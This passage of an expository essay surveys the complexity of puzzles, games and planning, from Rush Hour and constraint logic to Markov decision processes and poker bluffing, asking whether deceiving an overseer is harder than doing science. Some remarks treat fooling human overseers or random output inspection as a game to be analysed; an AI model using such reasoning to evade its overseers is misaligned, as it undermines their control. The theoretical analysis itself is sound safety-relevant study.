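Rush Hour solutions can be exponentially long, too long for a program with polynomial memory to store, so it is not obvious that the puzzle is in PSPACE. But a program that always guessed the right next move would only have to store the current position, replacing it after each move. It could therefore solve any solvable puzzle in polynomial memory.

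In 1970 Walter Savitch proved that a program can do without lucky guesses if it has enough extra memory. Whatever a guessing program can do with S bits of memory, an ordinary program can do with about S² bits.

The proof halves the solution repeatedly, as the reduction to TQBF does. If a position takes m bits to write down, there are at most 2ᵐ positions. The shortest solution never repeats a position, so m halvings reduce it to single moves. At each halving, the program tries every possible halfway position. For each one, it checks whether the first half can be done, then reuses the same memory to check the second half.

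For m = 100, the program stores about three positions for each of the 100 halvings, or 30,000 bits, which is less than four kilobytes. A program that kept a list of the positions it had visited might need 2¹⁰⁰ entries. Savitch's method saves memory because a program can reuse memory, but it can't reuse time, and the method can take around 2¹⁰¹⁰⁰ steps. Whether good guesses save *time* is the P versus NP question.

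### Constraint logic

Flake and Baum's Rush Hour proof inspired Hearn and Demaine to look for a single abstract puzzle that could stand in for many real ones. They called it constraint logic. The board is a network of points joined by lines, and every line has a direction and a weight of 1 or 2. At each point, the weights of the lines pointing into it must add up to at least a fixed amount, usually 2. A move reverses one line without breaking this rule at any point. The aim is to reverse a target line.

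Two kinds of point do most of the work:

- **An "and" point** joins two lines of weight 1 and one of weight 2. The heavy line can point away only if both light lines point in.
- **An "or" point** joins three lines of weight 2. Any one of them can point away as long as at least one other points in.

The formula from earlier, (x or y) and (not x or not y), makes a small puzzle. Each variable is a point with three lines of weight 1: an entry line and one line for each value. Two of the three must point in, so once the player has turned the entry line inwards, one value line can turn outwards, but not both. The four value lines lead to two "or" points, one for each clause, and those lead to an "and" point that controls the target. Small adapters join light lines to heavy ones. If the player chooses x true and y false, each clause has a line pointing into it, so both clause lines can turn and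 release the target. If the player chooses both true, the second clause has no line pointing into it, and the target stays where it is.

If each line can reverse only once, the player's choices are final and the puzzle is a form of SAT. Without that limit, the player can change a variable later, and the puzzle can also encode quantified formulas, using parts that Hearn describes in *Games, Puzzles, and Computation* (2006). A "there is" variable has a latch that holds its value while the player works on the rest of the formula. A "for every" variable has a second latch, which records that the rest of the formula was satisfied with the variable false. The way out opens only if that latch is set and the rest is then satisfied with the variable true.

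The single player therefore has to make Fred's choices as well as Tara's, trying all of Fred's options one after another. Each change to an outer variable resets the latches further in, so the number of moves grows exponentially, as in the Tower of Hanoi. With k "for every" variables, the player has to satisfy the formula at least 2ᵏ times, which is more than a million times for k = 20.

To prove a new puzzle PSPACE-hard, a designer only has to build the two kinds of point and the lines between them out of cars, boxes or blocks. The lines never need to cross, so the designer needs no crossing pattern.

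### Players and length

Small changes to the rules turn constraint logic into other kinds of game. In the version with no players, a fixed rule determines which lines reverse at each step. With two players, each line belongs to one of them, each has a target, and they take turns. In the team version, players can see only part of the board. Any of these can be short, with at most one reversal per line, or unlimited in length. Demaine and Hearn found that each version is complete for the class shown here:

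| Length | No players | One player | Two players | Teams with hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | P | NP | PSPACE | NEXPTIME |
| Unlimited | PSPACE | PSPACE | EXPTIME | Undecidable |
| Short example | Logic circuit | Sudoku | Hex | One hand of bridge |
| Long example | Game of Life on a finite grid | Rush Hour | Chess | A three-player constraint game |

NEXPTIME is the exponential-time counterpart of NP, with certificates that may be exponentially long. The examples illustrate the kind of game, and bridge itself is not known to be complete for its class.

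Adding an opponent to a one-player puzzle moves it up a class, from NP to PSPACE if the puzzle's length is limited and from PSPACE to EXPTIME if it isn't. Both steps are increases only if the classes differ, as most theorists believe. Removing the limit on length also moves a one-player puzzle from NP to PSPACE, the class of short two-player games. So a long problem for one agent can be as hard as a short game against an opponent, and comparing deception with science by counting players makes sense only if the two tasks have the same length.

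The column with no players fits the earlier point that predicting a long solitary computation can be as hard as winning a game. In *PSPACE-Completeness of Reversible Deterministic Systems* (2022), Demaine, Hearn and colleagues repaired an error in the original proof for the long version. They also proved that predicting an idealized computer made of colliding billiard balls is PSPACE-hard, even when only two balls move at a time.

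No scientist can make exponentially many moves. If an agent can take only polynomially many steps in a world that it can simulate quickly, its problem is back in NP, and adding an opponent would make a difference. But even a scientist who makes no moves may want to predict where the billiard balls will end up, and they can collide exponentially many times.

### One maze, one or two robots

The effect of an opponent is clearest when the one-player and two-player games use the same board. *Toward a General Complexity Theory of Motion Planning* (Demaine, Hendrickson and Lynch, 2020) studies robots in mazes whose passages change as robots go through them. If every passage closes permanently after one use, a single robot is unaffected, because the shortest route to its goal never visits the same junction twice and so never needs a closed passage. The problem is then ordinary route-finding, which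 is in P. If two players, each with a robot, take turns moving and race to their goals, every move can cut off a route the other player wanted, and deciding who wins is PSPACE-complete.

Finding a route for a single robot can be just as hard, even without a rival, when going through one passage opens or closes another and the robot can always undo its last step. Demaine and colleagues show that this problem is PSPACE-complete for one robot, and that a race between two robots is EXPTIME-complete.

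### Why Nim stays easy

Nim has an opponent, and the game can last exponentially long compared with its input, since a heap of a trillion counters takes only thirteen digits to write. It is in P all the same. As before, the first player wins by always leaving an even number of ones in every binary column. From heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the game might go like this:

| Move | Heaps afterwards | In binary |
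|---|---|---|
| First player takes 2 from the 3 | 1, 4, 5 | 001, 100, 101 |
| Opponent takes 3 from the 5 | 1, 4, 2 | 001, 100, 010 |
| First player takes 1 from the 4 | 1, 3, 2 | 001, 011, 010 |
| Opponent takes the whole 3 | 1, 0, 2 | 001, 000, 010 |
| First player takes 1 from the 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 001, 000, 001 |

The opponent takes one of the last two counters and the first player takes the other. A move changes only one heap, so each of the opponent's moves unbalances at least one column, and the first player can always restore the balance. Empty heaps are balanced, so the opponent never gets to take the last counter. The first player can answer every move without searching through the possible replies.

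In the 1930s Roland Sprague and Patrick Grundy independently showed that in any finite game where both players have the same moves available and a player who cannot move loses, every position is equivalent to a single Nim heap. The heap's size is the smallest whole number, counting from zero, that is not the heap size of any position one move away. The theory applies to Generalized Geography, which is PSPACE-complete, but Demaine and Hearn point out that the obvious way to compute the heap size goes through all the positions, and there can be exponentially many.

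The table therefore gives the maximum difficulty for each type of game, and a particular game may be much easier. Hearn observed that the games people play tend to be as hard as their type allows. He suspected that this has as much to do with psychology as with mathematics, since an easy game would bore its players. Human overseers aren't chosen for being interesting opponents, so there is less reason to expect that fooling one is as hard as the table's maximum.

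## Planning against chance

Planning under chance is a closer model of science than a sliding-block puzzle such as Rush Hour. A car in Rush Hour always goes where the player moves it, but the same experiment can succeed one day and fail the next, even though no opponent is working against the experimenter. Planning under chance also helps to show whether games are hard because the opponent is hostile or because the player has to prepare for many possible events.

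### A coin in place of Fred

*Games against nature* (Papadimitriou, 1985) replaces Fred with a coin. Tara still sets the "there is" variables, but coin tosses set all the others. The problem is to decide whether she can make the formula true with at least a given probability. Researchers now call this problem stochastic satisfiability.

Take the formula (x or y) and (not x or not y) again. Tara sets y, and either Fred or a fair coin sets x:

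| Order | Against Fred | Against the coin |
|---|---|---|
| x first, then y | Tara always wins | Tara always wins |
| y first, then x | Tara always loses | Tara wins half the time |

When Tara goes first, she loses every game against Fred but only half of her games against the coin. If the coin lands first but stays hidden under a cup, she has to choose y without knowing x, so she wins half the time, just as she does when she moves before the coin.

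The recursive program for quantified formulas also works here if it averages the two results at each coin toss. At each of Tara's variables, it takes the larger result. It still stores just the current line of play and a few numbers, so the problem is in PSPACE. The problem is also PSPACE-hard, because the required probability can be 1. Every sequence of tosses might occur, so Tara is certain to win only if she has an answer to all of them, which is what she needs to beat Fred.

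Deciding whether Tara can win with probability at least one half is just as hard as deciding whether she can win with certainty. If we add an opening coin toss that makes her lose at once on tails, her chance of winning halves. It then reaches one half only if she could win the original game with certainty.

Both arguments depend on perfect play in the original game, which a real planner rarely needs. Suppose Tara wins unless all 50 of the other player's variables are true. Fred beats her every time, but she loses to the coin only about once in 10¹⁵ games. The general problem is still hard when some failures are allowed. Results about interactive proofs, in which a checker asks a powerful prover random questions, imply that it is PSPACE-hard even to distinguish games Tara can always win from games she can win at most one time in a thousand.

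The coin does make it easier to test a strategy that Tara already has. Simulating 10,000 games usually gives her chance of winning to within about one percentage point. Against Fred, 10,000 games might never include the one sequence of moves that beats her, just as ordinary games did not reveal KataGo's weakness to the ring attack.

Many games have both an opponent and dice. *An ASP-based approach to Solving General Stochastic Two-Player Games* (2026) translates such games into formulas with all three kinds of variable, where each chance variable has its own probability of being true. The recursive program can handle these formulas too if it takes the smaller result at each of Fred's variables.

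### Markov decision processes

Planners usually describe a random world as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward or penalty for each step. The probabilities depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, like a strategy in a game.

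For example, a chemist has a few days to grow a crystal. Cooling the solution quickly produces a crystal within a day with probability 0.5 and otherwise ruins the solution. Cooling it slowly produces a seed after one day. On each later day, the seed becomes a crystal with probability 0.8 and otherwise remains a seed.

| Days left | Best first step | Chance from the solution | Chance from a seed |
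|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cool quickly | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | Cool slowly | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| 3 | Cool slowly | 0.96 | 0.992 |

Each row follows from the one above it. With three days left, cooling slowly gives the chemist a seed with two days left, and the second row puts the chance of success from there at 0.96. In general, if Vₜ(s) is the best chance of success from state s with t steps left, then

Vₜ(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₜ₋₁(s′),

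where the sum covers every next state s′ and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching it. This method is called dynamic programming. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, it takes about a billion multiplications, which a computer can do in seconds.

Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis published the main results on the difficulty of such problems in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987). Finding an optimal policy takes polynomial time, whether the agent has a fixed number of steps or plans for an unlimited future. The problem is also complete for P, so a large number of processors working in parallel probably could not solve it much faster. They can when actions have no random effects, so chance adds some difficulty.

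Planning against chance is in P when the input lists every state. Papadimitriou's coin game is also a Markov decision process, with one state for each way of setting the first few variables, but its input is a formula, and it is PSPACE-complete. With 100 variables, the game has about 2.5 × 10³⁰ states, though the formula may fit on a page. Dynamic programming takes polynomial time in the length of the list of states, not the length of the formula. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* reports that for some very compact descriptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute an optimal policy, a result that doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture.

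Another player can also be treated as part of the random environment if their strategy is fixed, as the frozen copy of KataGo was for its adversary. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that this no longer holds if the other players are learning at the same time. An overseer who inspects outputs at random with a fixed probability would also be part of the environment.

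### Experiments and hidden states

The chemist could see whether there was a seed, but in a partially observed Markov decision process the agent can't see the state directly. It receives only observations, whose probabilities depend on the state. The agent can keep track of what it knows by assigning a probability to each possible state.

Suppose a compound is equally likely to be active or inactive, and a test gives the right result 80% of the time. After one positive result, the probability that the compound is active rises to 0.8, and after a second it rises to 0.94. If the second result is negative instead, the probability returns to 0.5. A researcher might stop after two positive results but try a better test after mixed ones.

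A plan that depends on test results has to cover every possible sequence of results. With 20 tests of two possible results each, it has 2²⁰ − 1 decision points, just over a million. It is like the table of Tara's strategy, with test results in place of Fred's moves.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning with hidden states over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, even when the input lists every state. The main idea is to turn a quantified formula into a planning problem:

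1. Chance picks one clause of the formula at the start and keeps it hidden from the agent.
2. The agent sets the "there is" variables in order, while visible coin tosses set the "for every" variables.
3. A hidden flag records whether any value so far makes the chosen clause true.
4. The agent fails if the flag is still off at the end.

Any clause might have been the one picked at random, so the agent is certain to succeed exactly when it can make every clause true however the coins land. In the running example, suppose the coin makes x true and the agent then makes y true. This makes the second clause false, and that clause was picked with probability one half, so the agent fails half the time.

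Each state records only the chosen clause, the current variable and the flag. With 100 variables and 400 clauses, that makes about 80,000 states. If the agent could see the clause, it would only have to make that one clause true, which is easy. In Generalized Geography, Fred picks a clause after seeing all the values. Here a random choice at the beginning has the same effect because the agent can't see it, so no opponent is needed.

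The number of alternations depends on how often the agent can react to what it observes. If a scientist has to fix a series of experiments in advance, the list is a short certificate. A checker can go through it and update the probability of each state, so deciding whether a good enough list exists is in NP. The problem becomes PSPACE-complete when each result can determine the next experiment. Adaptive research can achieve more than a fixed schedule, but the best adaptive plan is apparently harder to find.

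A nearly optimal plan can be just as hard to find. According to *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, a polynomial-time algorithm that guarantees a result within a constant factor or a constant amount of the best would imply P = NP for some versions of the problem and P = PSPACE for others. For still other versions it would imply P = EXPTIME, which is known to be false, so no such algorithm exists for them.

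Limiting the agent to short policies makes planning somewhat easier. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that the problem is then complete for NP^PP, a class within PSPACE. In effect, a solver guesses a short policy and then uses a powerful counting oracle to work out how often it succeeds. By Toda's theorem, this class still contains every game with a fixed number of turns.

### Planning without a deadline

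Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 2003 that when states are hidden and the number of steps is unlimited, it is undecidable whether a plan exists that succeeds with more than a given probability. Any program for this problem will give a wrong answer or run forever on some inputs.

The chess problems in the previous sections are at least decidable, since a program can list all the positions. A hidden-state problem may have only a few states, but the agent's probabilities can have any number of digits. Take a hidden switch that starts in the "off" position and has two actions:

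- Action A turns the switch off with probability one half and otherwise leaves it alone. If the probability of "on" was p, it is now p/2.
- Action B turns the switch on with probability one half and otherwise leaves it alone. The probability of "on" is now p/2 + 1/2.

In binary, A puts a 0 directly after the point and B puts a 1 there. The sequence B, A, B changes the probability from 0 to 0.1, then 0.01, then 0.101. The digits record every action so far in reverse order, although the switch has only two states. Proofs of undecidability use probabilities like this to check a record of a computer's run. A plan exceeds the required probability only if it describes a genuine run that halts, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a program halts.

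*Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) states that such problems remain undecidable when there is only one possible observation, for both total and long-run average reward. The agent then learns nothing as it acts, so a plan is an endless list of actions. The result depends on exact thresholds and unlimited time. If each reward counts for a fixed fraction less than the one before, a program can compute the best value to any desired accuracy by ignoring rewards in the distant future.

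### Two players with every position listed

Many games with an opponent are easy when the input lists every position. The simplest case is reachability, where the players move a token along arrows and Tara tries to bring it to a target. With one player, this is ordinary route-finding. With two, a program can label the winning positions as in the proof that long games are in EXPTIME. The labelling takes polynomial time in the number of positions, so the problem is in P.

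The opponent still makes some difference to how much memory known methods need. Savitch's method can decide whether a route connects two points in a network of a million points using only a few thousand bits of working memory. Two-player reachability is complete for P, and no known method for it uses so little memory.

The complexity of listed games is less clear when they also involve chance or never end. In a simple stochastic game, some positions belong to Tara, some to Fred and some to chance, and the question is whether Tara can reach the target with probability at least one half. In a mean-payoff game, the token moves forever, each move gives Tara a positive or negative number of points, and she wants a high long-run average. In a parity game, each position has a whole number, and Tara wins if the largest number that comes up infinitely often is even. Parity games are important in software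 verification because they can express whether a program keeps behaving correctly forever.

Both players in these games can play optimally by always making the same move from the same position. A table of Tara's moves is therefore a short certificate that she can win, because once her moves are fixed, only Fred has choices left, and a polynomial-time algorithm can find his best response. Likewise, a table of Fred's moves is a short certificate that she can't win. So the problems are in both NP and coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates.

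If one of these problems were NP-complete, NP would equal coNP, which most theorists doubt. So deciding who wins an endless game against a perfect opponent is probably easier than solving generalized Sudoku, as long as every position is listed.

A best response to one opponent may still be a poor strategy overall. Suppose Tara can stay at her position forever and earn nothing, or pay 2 to move the token to Fred's position. Fred can then keep it there or send it back, and neither costs her anything. If he always keeps it, Tara pays only once and her long-run average is still zero, so moving is a best response. If he always sends it back, the same strategy loses an average of 1 per move. Dorfman and Zwick (2026), in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, proved that finding an optimal strategy for one player is essentially as hard as solving a mean-payoff game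 from scratch, even when an optimal strategy for the other player is known.

### From exponential to quasipolynomial time

In 2017 Cristian Calude, Sanjay Jain, Bakhadyr Khoussainov, Wei Li and Frank Stephan published a much faster algorithm for parity games. Its running time is quasipolynomial, which means that the exponent of n grows only as fast as a power of log n. Computational Complexity's *Favorite Theorems* (2024) describes this as nearly polynomial. The algorithm adds a small scoreboard that summarizes the play so far and shows when Tara has done enough to win. This turns the endless game into a reachability game with quasipolynomially many positions.

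Gurvich, Karzanov and Khachiyan asked in 1988 whether mean-payoff games have a polynomial-time algorithm. *The Number of Tropical Order Types and Coherent Matching Fields* (2026) notes that nobody knows a polynomial-time reduction from these games to parity games, so the 2017 result on parity games did not settle their complexity.

Chen, Li and Yannakakis (2026) explain in *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points* that all three kinds of game reduce to the same numerical problem. For a simple stochastic game, a program first guesses Tara's chance of winning from each position. It then replaces each guess with the largest guess among the next positions if Tara moves, the smallest if Fred moves, or the average if chance moves.

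Suppose Tara can go to a coin toss or to an exit where she wins with probability 0.4. Heads wins the game for her, and tails leads to Fred. He can return the token to Tara or take another exit, where she wins with probability 0.3. Starting from zero, the guesses change like this:

| Round | Tara's position | Coin toss | Fred's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
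| 3 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.3 |

Further rounds change nothing, so these are the correct values. In other games, the guesses may approach the correct values so slowly that the method takes exponentially many rounds.

*A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for $\ell_\infty$ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) gives a faster way to reach the fixed point, the set of values that another round leaves unchanged. The algorithm treats the values as the coordinates of a point and keeps a cube that contains the fixed point. At each step it cuts an eighth off the cube along each coordinate, from whichever end it can safely remove. To find the safe ends, it splits the coordinates into two groups, solves smaller problems for each group, and combines many weak answers by majority vote. The algorithm solves simple stochastic games in quasipolynomial time, and known reductions extend the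 result to mean-payoff and parity games.

OpenAI's release of 6 October also included quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff and stochastic games. These algorithms rely on special properties of the games. *OpenAI Math Collection* marks which parts of the release have Lean formalizations, and Xie notes in *What the Machine Invented* (2026) that most of the manuscripts have none. Soleymani and Farina proved the quasipolynomial bound separately and by a more general method, so it does not depend on the status of OpenAI's manuscripts.

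Neither result is practical for large games in the worst case. Ignoring constants, Soleymani and Farina's bound grows roughly like 2^((log n)³), which is about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ for a game with a million positions. But the hardest games may become easier when their payments change slightly. *Smoothed analysis of policy iteration and value iteration* (2026) studies mean-payoff games with small random changes to the payments, and Soleymani and Farina report that this line of work has produced polynomial-time algorithms for these randomly changed games.

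Whether all these games are in P is still open. A polynomial-time algorithm for a more general problem, finding a fixed point of any function whose outputs never fall when its inputs rise, would have shown that they are. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) shows that no such algorithm exists if any one of several standard assumptions holds. The games could still be in P, since they are only special cases of that problem.

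### Chance and opponents compared

The effect of an opponent depends heavily on how the input describes the world. For problems of reaching a goal when the current state is visible, the general classes are:

| Description of the world | One agent, no chance | One agent against chance | Two players, no chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every state listed | P | P | P |
| Compact, polynomially many moves | NP | PSPACE | PSPACE |
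| Compact, no limit on moves | PSPACE | EXPTIME | EXPTIME |

The last two columns are the same, so replacing the opponent with random events does not lower the class in any row. Describing the world compactly instead of listing its states raises the class, even with a single agent and no chance. The jump from P to PSPACE that seems to come from an opponent therefore also depends on the compact description. Hidden states can cause the same jump for an agent planning alone against chance, even when every state is listed.

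This weakens the case that deception is harder than science. A scientist's world has a compact description, if it has one at all, and most of its state is hidden. Both features make planning harder, but better instruments can reveal more of the state. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026) shows that planning time falls to quasipolynomial when the observations carry enough information to identify the hidden state.

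## Poker and other games with hidden information

Poker is a closer model of deception than chess or Go because it has hidden cards, and playing it well includes misleading the opponent. In chess, both players can see the whole position. A planner with hidden states also lacks information, but nobody is withholding it on purpose.

### Situations that look the same

A poker player with a queen who faces a bet would like to call if the opponent has a jack and fold if the opponent has a king. The player can't tell these situations apart, so they belong to what game theorists call an information set. A strategy assigns one move, or one set of probabilities for moves, to each information set, so it has to treat both situations alike. Garrido-Merchán explains that an information set plays the same role as the record of past actions and observations in planning with hidden states.

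A variant of the earlier formula game, which Tara wins when x and y differ, shows why probabilities matter. Fred sets x and Tara sets y at the same time, in secret. If Tara always chooses "true", Fred can learn to choose "true" as well and win every game. If she tosses a fair coin, she wins half her games on average, whatever he does.

Neither player can force a win here, so the analysis concerns how much each can guarantee on average. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss has a value. One player has a strategy that guarantees at least this value on average, and the other has a strategy that concedes no more. These two strategies form an equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

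### Forced wins with private information

The main worst-case theorems about hidden information still concern forced wins. In *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information*, Reif (1984) studied long games in which each player has a private part of the position. He proved that deciding the outcome is complete for doubly exponential time, which grows like 2^(2ⁿ), a number with 309 digits when n = 10.

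*Decision Algorithms for Multiplayer Games of Incomplete Information* (Reif and Peterson, 1981) sets out the conditions for this kind of result. A position must fit in limited memory, though play may last very long. A strategy must choose a single move without randomness, based only on what the player has seen, and must win against every line of play.

The extra exponential comes from tracking every full position that fits what a player has seen, since a safe move has to work for all of them. If a position takes m bits, there are up to 2ᵐ positions, so a list of the possible ones can take 2ᵐ bits. This list becomes the position in a new game with nothing hidden. Solving a long game takes time exponential in the size of its positions, so the total time is doubly exponential in m.

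In a blindfold game, the player never sees anything that the opponent changes. Reif and Peterson class Battleship and Mastermind as blindfold games because the hidden ships or pegs stay where they are. The player is then solving a puzzle like Rush Hour on an exponentially large board, and Reif showed that the general problem is complete for exponential space.

Both theorems measure how hard it is to act safely on partial knowledge, not how hard it is to deceive an opponent. A forced win has to beat every legal sequence of moves, including the moves of an opponent who guesses all the hidden facts correctly. Reif and Peterson point out that whether a player has a forced win therefore stays the same if the opponent can see everything, and nobody can bluff such an opponent.

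### Teammates who see different things

Games with hidden information are harder to solve when teammates cannot share what they see. Suppose Tara has a partner, Tom, and Fred sets two groups of variables. Tara sees only the first group before she sets her variables, and Tom sees only the second before he sets his. They can agree on a plan in advance, but with 50 variables in each of Fred's groups, the plan may need two tables of 2⁵⁰ entries each.

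Peterson and Reif proved that short team games of this kind are NEXPTIME-complete, and Demaine and Hearn used that result to derive the corresponding entry in the constraint-logic table. NEXPTIME contains EXPTIME, so these games provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. The lack of a polynomial-time algorithm is only conjectured for short two-player games with nothing hidden.

A team's problem can be hard even without an opponent. Garrido-Merchán describes a 2002 result by Daniel Bernstein and colleagues about two agents who cooperate in a random world but make different observations. Determining how well they can do is NEXPTIME-complete when the number of steps is smaller than the number of states, even if the input lists every state. The difficulty comes from dividing the information between the agents.

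Whether an algorithm can decide who wins a long team game depends on how the teammates' views are related. It can if the views are nested, meaning that each teammate sees everything the next one sees. *Lower bounds for multiplayer noncooperative games of incomplete information* shows that each additional group with its own view can add another exponential to the difficulty. If the views are not nested, the problem can be undecidable even with only three players and a finite board.

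Peterson and Reif announced the undecidability result in 1979, but Demaine and Hearn found problems in the proof. One game Peterson and Reif had called undecidable is decidable. The proof also required that players not know how many turns the others had taken. Demaine and Hearn proved the result for games in which everyone moves in a fixed order, provided a player can reverse several lines of the constraint-logic board in one turn. They left open the case of one reversal per turn.

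In the proof, the opponent checks two teammates against each other, like a detective questioning two suspects in separate rooms. To win, the teammates must each recite the full record of a program's run, a series of snapshots of its state, one symbol at a time until the program halts. Each teammate recites two copies of the record, and on every turn the opponent privately tells each one which copy to continue, so neither knows how far the other has got. If two copies are at the same point, their symbols must match, and if one is exactly one snapshot ahead, it must follow from the other by the program's rules.

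The opponent needs to remember only a few symbols to make these checks, so a finite board is enough. The opponent might catch any symbol the team makes up, so the team is certain to win only if it can recite a genuine run that halts. As with planning without a deadline, no algorithm can decide in general whether such a run exists.

The board in the proof is finite, but the players can remember a game of any length. Reif and Peterson show that the problem becomes decidable when a strategy may depend only on a fixed number of recent positions. Real players have limited memories, so the undecidability result does not directly apply to them.

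### Kuhn poker and its game tree

For two players, however, equilibrium strategies can be found in time polynomial in the size of the game tree when the input is the whole tree, with a branch for every deal and every sequence of moves. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo showed how in 1992, and their later work with Bernhard von Stengel made the method much more compact. The method requires that one player's gain be the other's loss and that neither player forget anything they have seen or done.

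A tiny version of poker shows how the method works. The mathematician Harold Kuhn solved it in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* in 1950. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and takes one card.

1. The first player checks (passes) or bets one more chip.
2. After a bet, the second player folds and loses the pot, or calls by matching the bet.
3. After a check, the second player also checks or bets. If the second player bets, the first player folds or calls.
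4. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

Each player has six information sets with two options each, so each has 2⁶ = 64 complete plans. The number of plans grows exponentially, so finding the best mixture of them would be hopeless in a larger game. Von Stengel's method instead assigns a weight to each sequence of the player's own moves. With a jack, the first player's sequences are "bet", "check", "check then fold" and "check then call". The first player has four weights for each of the three cards, plus a starting weight of 1, for a total of 13.

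The weights satisfy linear equations. For each card, "bet" and "check" add up to 1, and "check then fold" and "check then call" add up to "check". The average winnings against any fixed opponent are a weighted sum of these numbers. Finding the best guaranteed average is therefore a linear program, which known algorithms solve in polynomial time.

This does not contradict Reif's theorem. His input is a short description of the rules, which can generate an enormous game tree, and he studied guaranteed wins rather than average payoffs.

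The condition about memory also excludes most teams. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) considers two players who collude in three-player poker. Their team is equivalent to a single player who sees one hand at a time and keeps forgetting the other. Koller and Megiddo proved that solving game trees with forgetful players is NP-hard in general. How much computation the new method needs depends on how much the teammates' information differs. If they all have the same information, the combined player forgets nothing.

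### Why a good player bluffs

Betting with the jack in Kuhn poker is a pure bluff, since it is the lowest card. Suppose the first player bets with a jack with probability b and with a king with probability k, and always checks with a queen. When the second player has a queen and faces a bet, calling wins two chips against a jack and loses two against a king, while folding loses one chip either way. The two options are equally good when

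2b − 2k = −(b + k), which gives k = 3b.

The first player should bet with a king exactly three times as often as with a jack. If the first player bluffs with the jack more often than that ratio allows, the second player gains by always calling with a queen, and if less often, by always folding it. The bluffing rate b can be anything from 0 to 1/3. When the first player checks with a queen and the second player bets, the first player should call with probability b + 1/3. The second player has only one equilibrium strategy, which includes bluffing with a jack a third of the time after a check and calling with a queen a third of the time after a bet.

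With the highest bluffing rate, the first player bets a third of all jacks and every king. The six possible deals then have these average results:

| First player's card | Second player's card | First player's average result in chips |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | −2/3 |
| Jack | King | −4/3 |
| Queen | Jack | +1 |
| Queen | King | −5/3 |
| King | Jack | +1 |
| King | Queen | +4/3 |

In the first row, the first player bets a third of the time. On average, those bets break even, because the second player folds two times out of three. Otherwise the first player checks and loses one chip. The six results add up to −1/3, and the deals are equally likely, so the value of the game is −1/18, which means the first player loses an average of about 5.6 chips per hundred hands.

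If the first player bets every king but never bluffs, an opponent who knows this will fold every queen to a bet. The first player's loss then doubles to 1/9 of a chip per hand, even if he or she plays queens as well as possible. Bluffing with every jack raises the loss to 5/18, because the opponent then calls with every queen.

In Kuhn's solution, the bluffing rate depends on the stakes, not on an estimate of whether the opponent is timid or suspicious. If the bet is more than the ante but less than twice the ante, the first player never bluffs. If it is exactly twice the ante, neither player bluffs and the game is even. Kuhn remarked that people thought the psychology of bluffing put poker beyond mathematics.

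Bluffing can result from ordinary optimization, so a program doesn't need a model of its opponent to bluff well. But equilibrium play only protects the program from being outguessed. To win more than the game's value against a weak opponent, it may need to know that opponent's habits.

### Programs that play poker

The game tree of full-sized poker is too large to solve directly with a linear program. Most successful programs instead use counterfactual regret minimization, introduced by Martin Zinkevich and colleagues in 2007. The program plays against itself. For each option in each information set, it keeps a running total of how much better that option would have done than its actual play. These totals are called regrets, and the program then chooses options in proportion to their positive regrets.

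Garrido-Merchán illustrates the rule with rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always plays rock. In the first round, the learner plays each option with probability one third, for an average score of 0. Paper would have scored 1, so paper's regret rises to 1, and the learner plays paper from then on. When two learners use the rule against each other, their current strategies keep cycling, but their average strategies settle close to one third for each option after 20,000 rounds. In two-player poker, the average strategies approach an equilibrium in the same way.

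These are the best-known results in poker, with amounts in big blinds, the forced bet that serves as the unit of stakes:

| Program | Game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cepheus, 2015 | Two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes | The best possible opponent wins less than 0.001 big blinds per hand |
| Libratus, 2017 | Two-player hold'em with free bet sizes | Beat four professionals by 0.147 big blinds per hand over 120,000 hands |
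| Pluribus, 2019 | Six-player hold'em with free bet sizes | Beat professionals by about 0.048 big blinds per hand over 10,000 hands |

Michael Bowling and the colleagues who built Cepheus with him described its game, heads-up limit Texas hold'em, as "essentially solved", meaning that even someone who played against Cepheus for a lifetime could not confidently tell its strategy from a perfect one. They calculated that Cepheus would lose almost nothing even to the opponent best able to exploit it, whereas self-play left KataGo with a weakness that a poor player could exploit. Nearly perfect play was therefore possible in this game despite the hidden information. The game has about 3 × 10¹⁷ possible situations, fewer than checkers.

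Libratus had no such guarantee. It improved its strategy overnight during the match by working out how to play the situations that its human opponents had been trying to exploit. Pluribus played games with more than two players, where an equilibrium strategy guarantees much less because it can lose if the other players depart from theirs. *Learning to Play* (2026) nonetheless counts Pluribus's victory over top players among the main successes in games with hidden information.

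General-purpose learning methods are less reliable even in small games. *BluffJAX* (2026) tested several on Kuhn poker and the slightly larger Leduc poker. Two standard reinforcement learning methods easily beat random play in Kuhn poker, but their strategies tended to oscillate instead of settling into an equilibrium.

Language models have a related weakness. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) had them play a version of the secret-choice game with unequal prizes. In nine replies, Claude Haiku 5.5 correctly calculated the probabilities it should use but then chose an action because its probability was larger, which makes a player completely predictable if they reason this way every time.

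### Cicero and negotiation

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory in Europe. They negotiate in private but don't have to keep their promises. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time.

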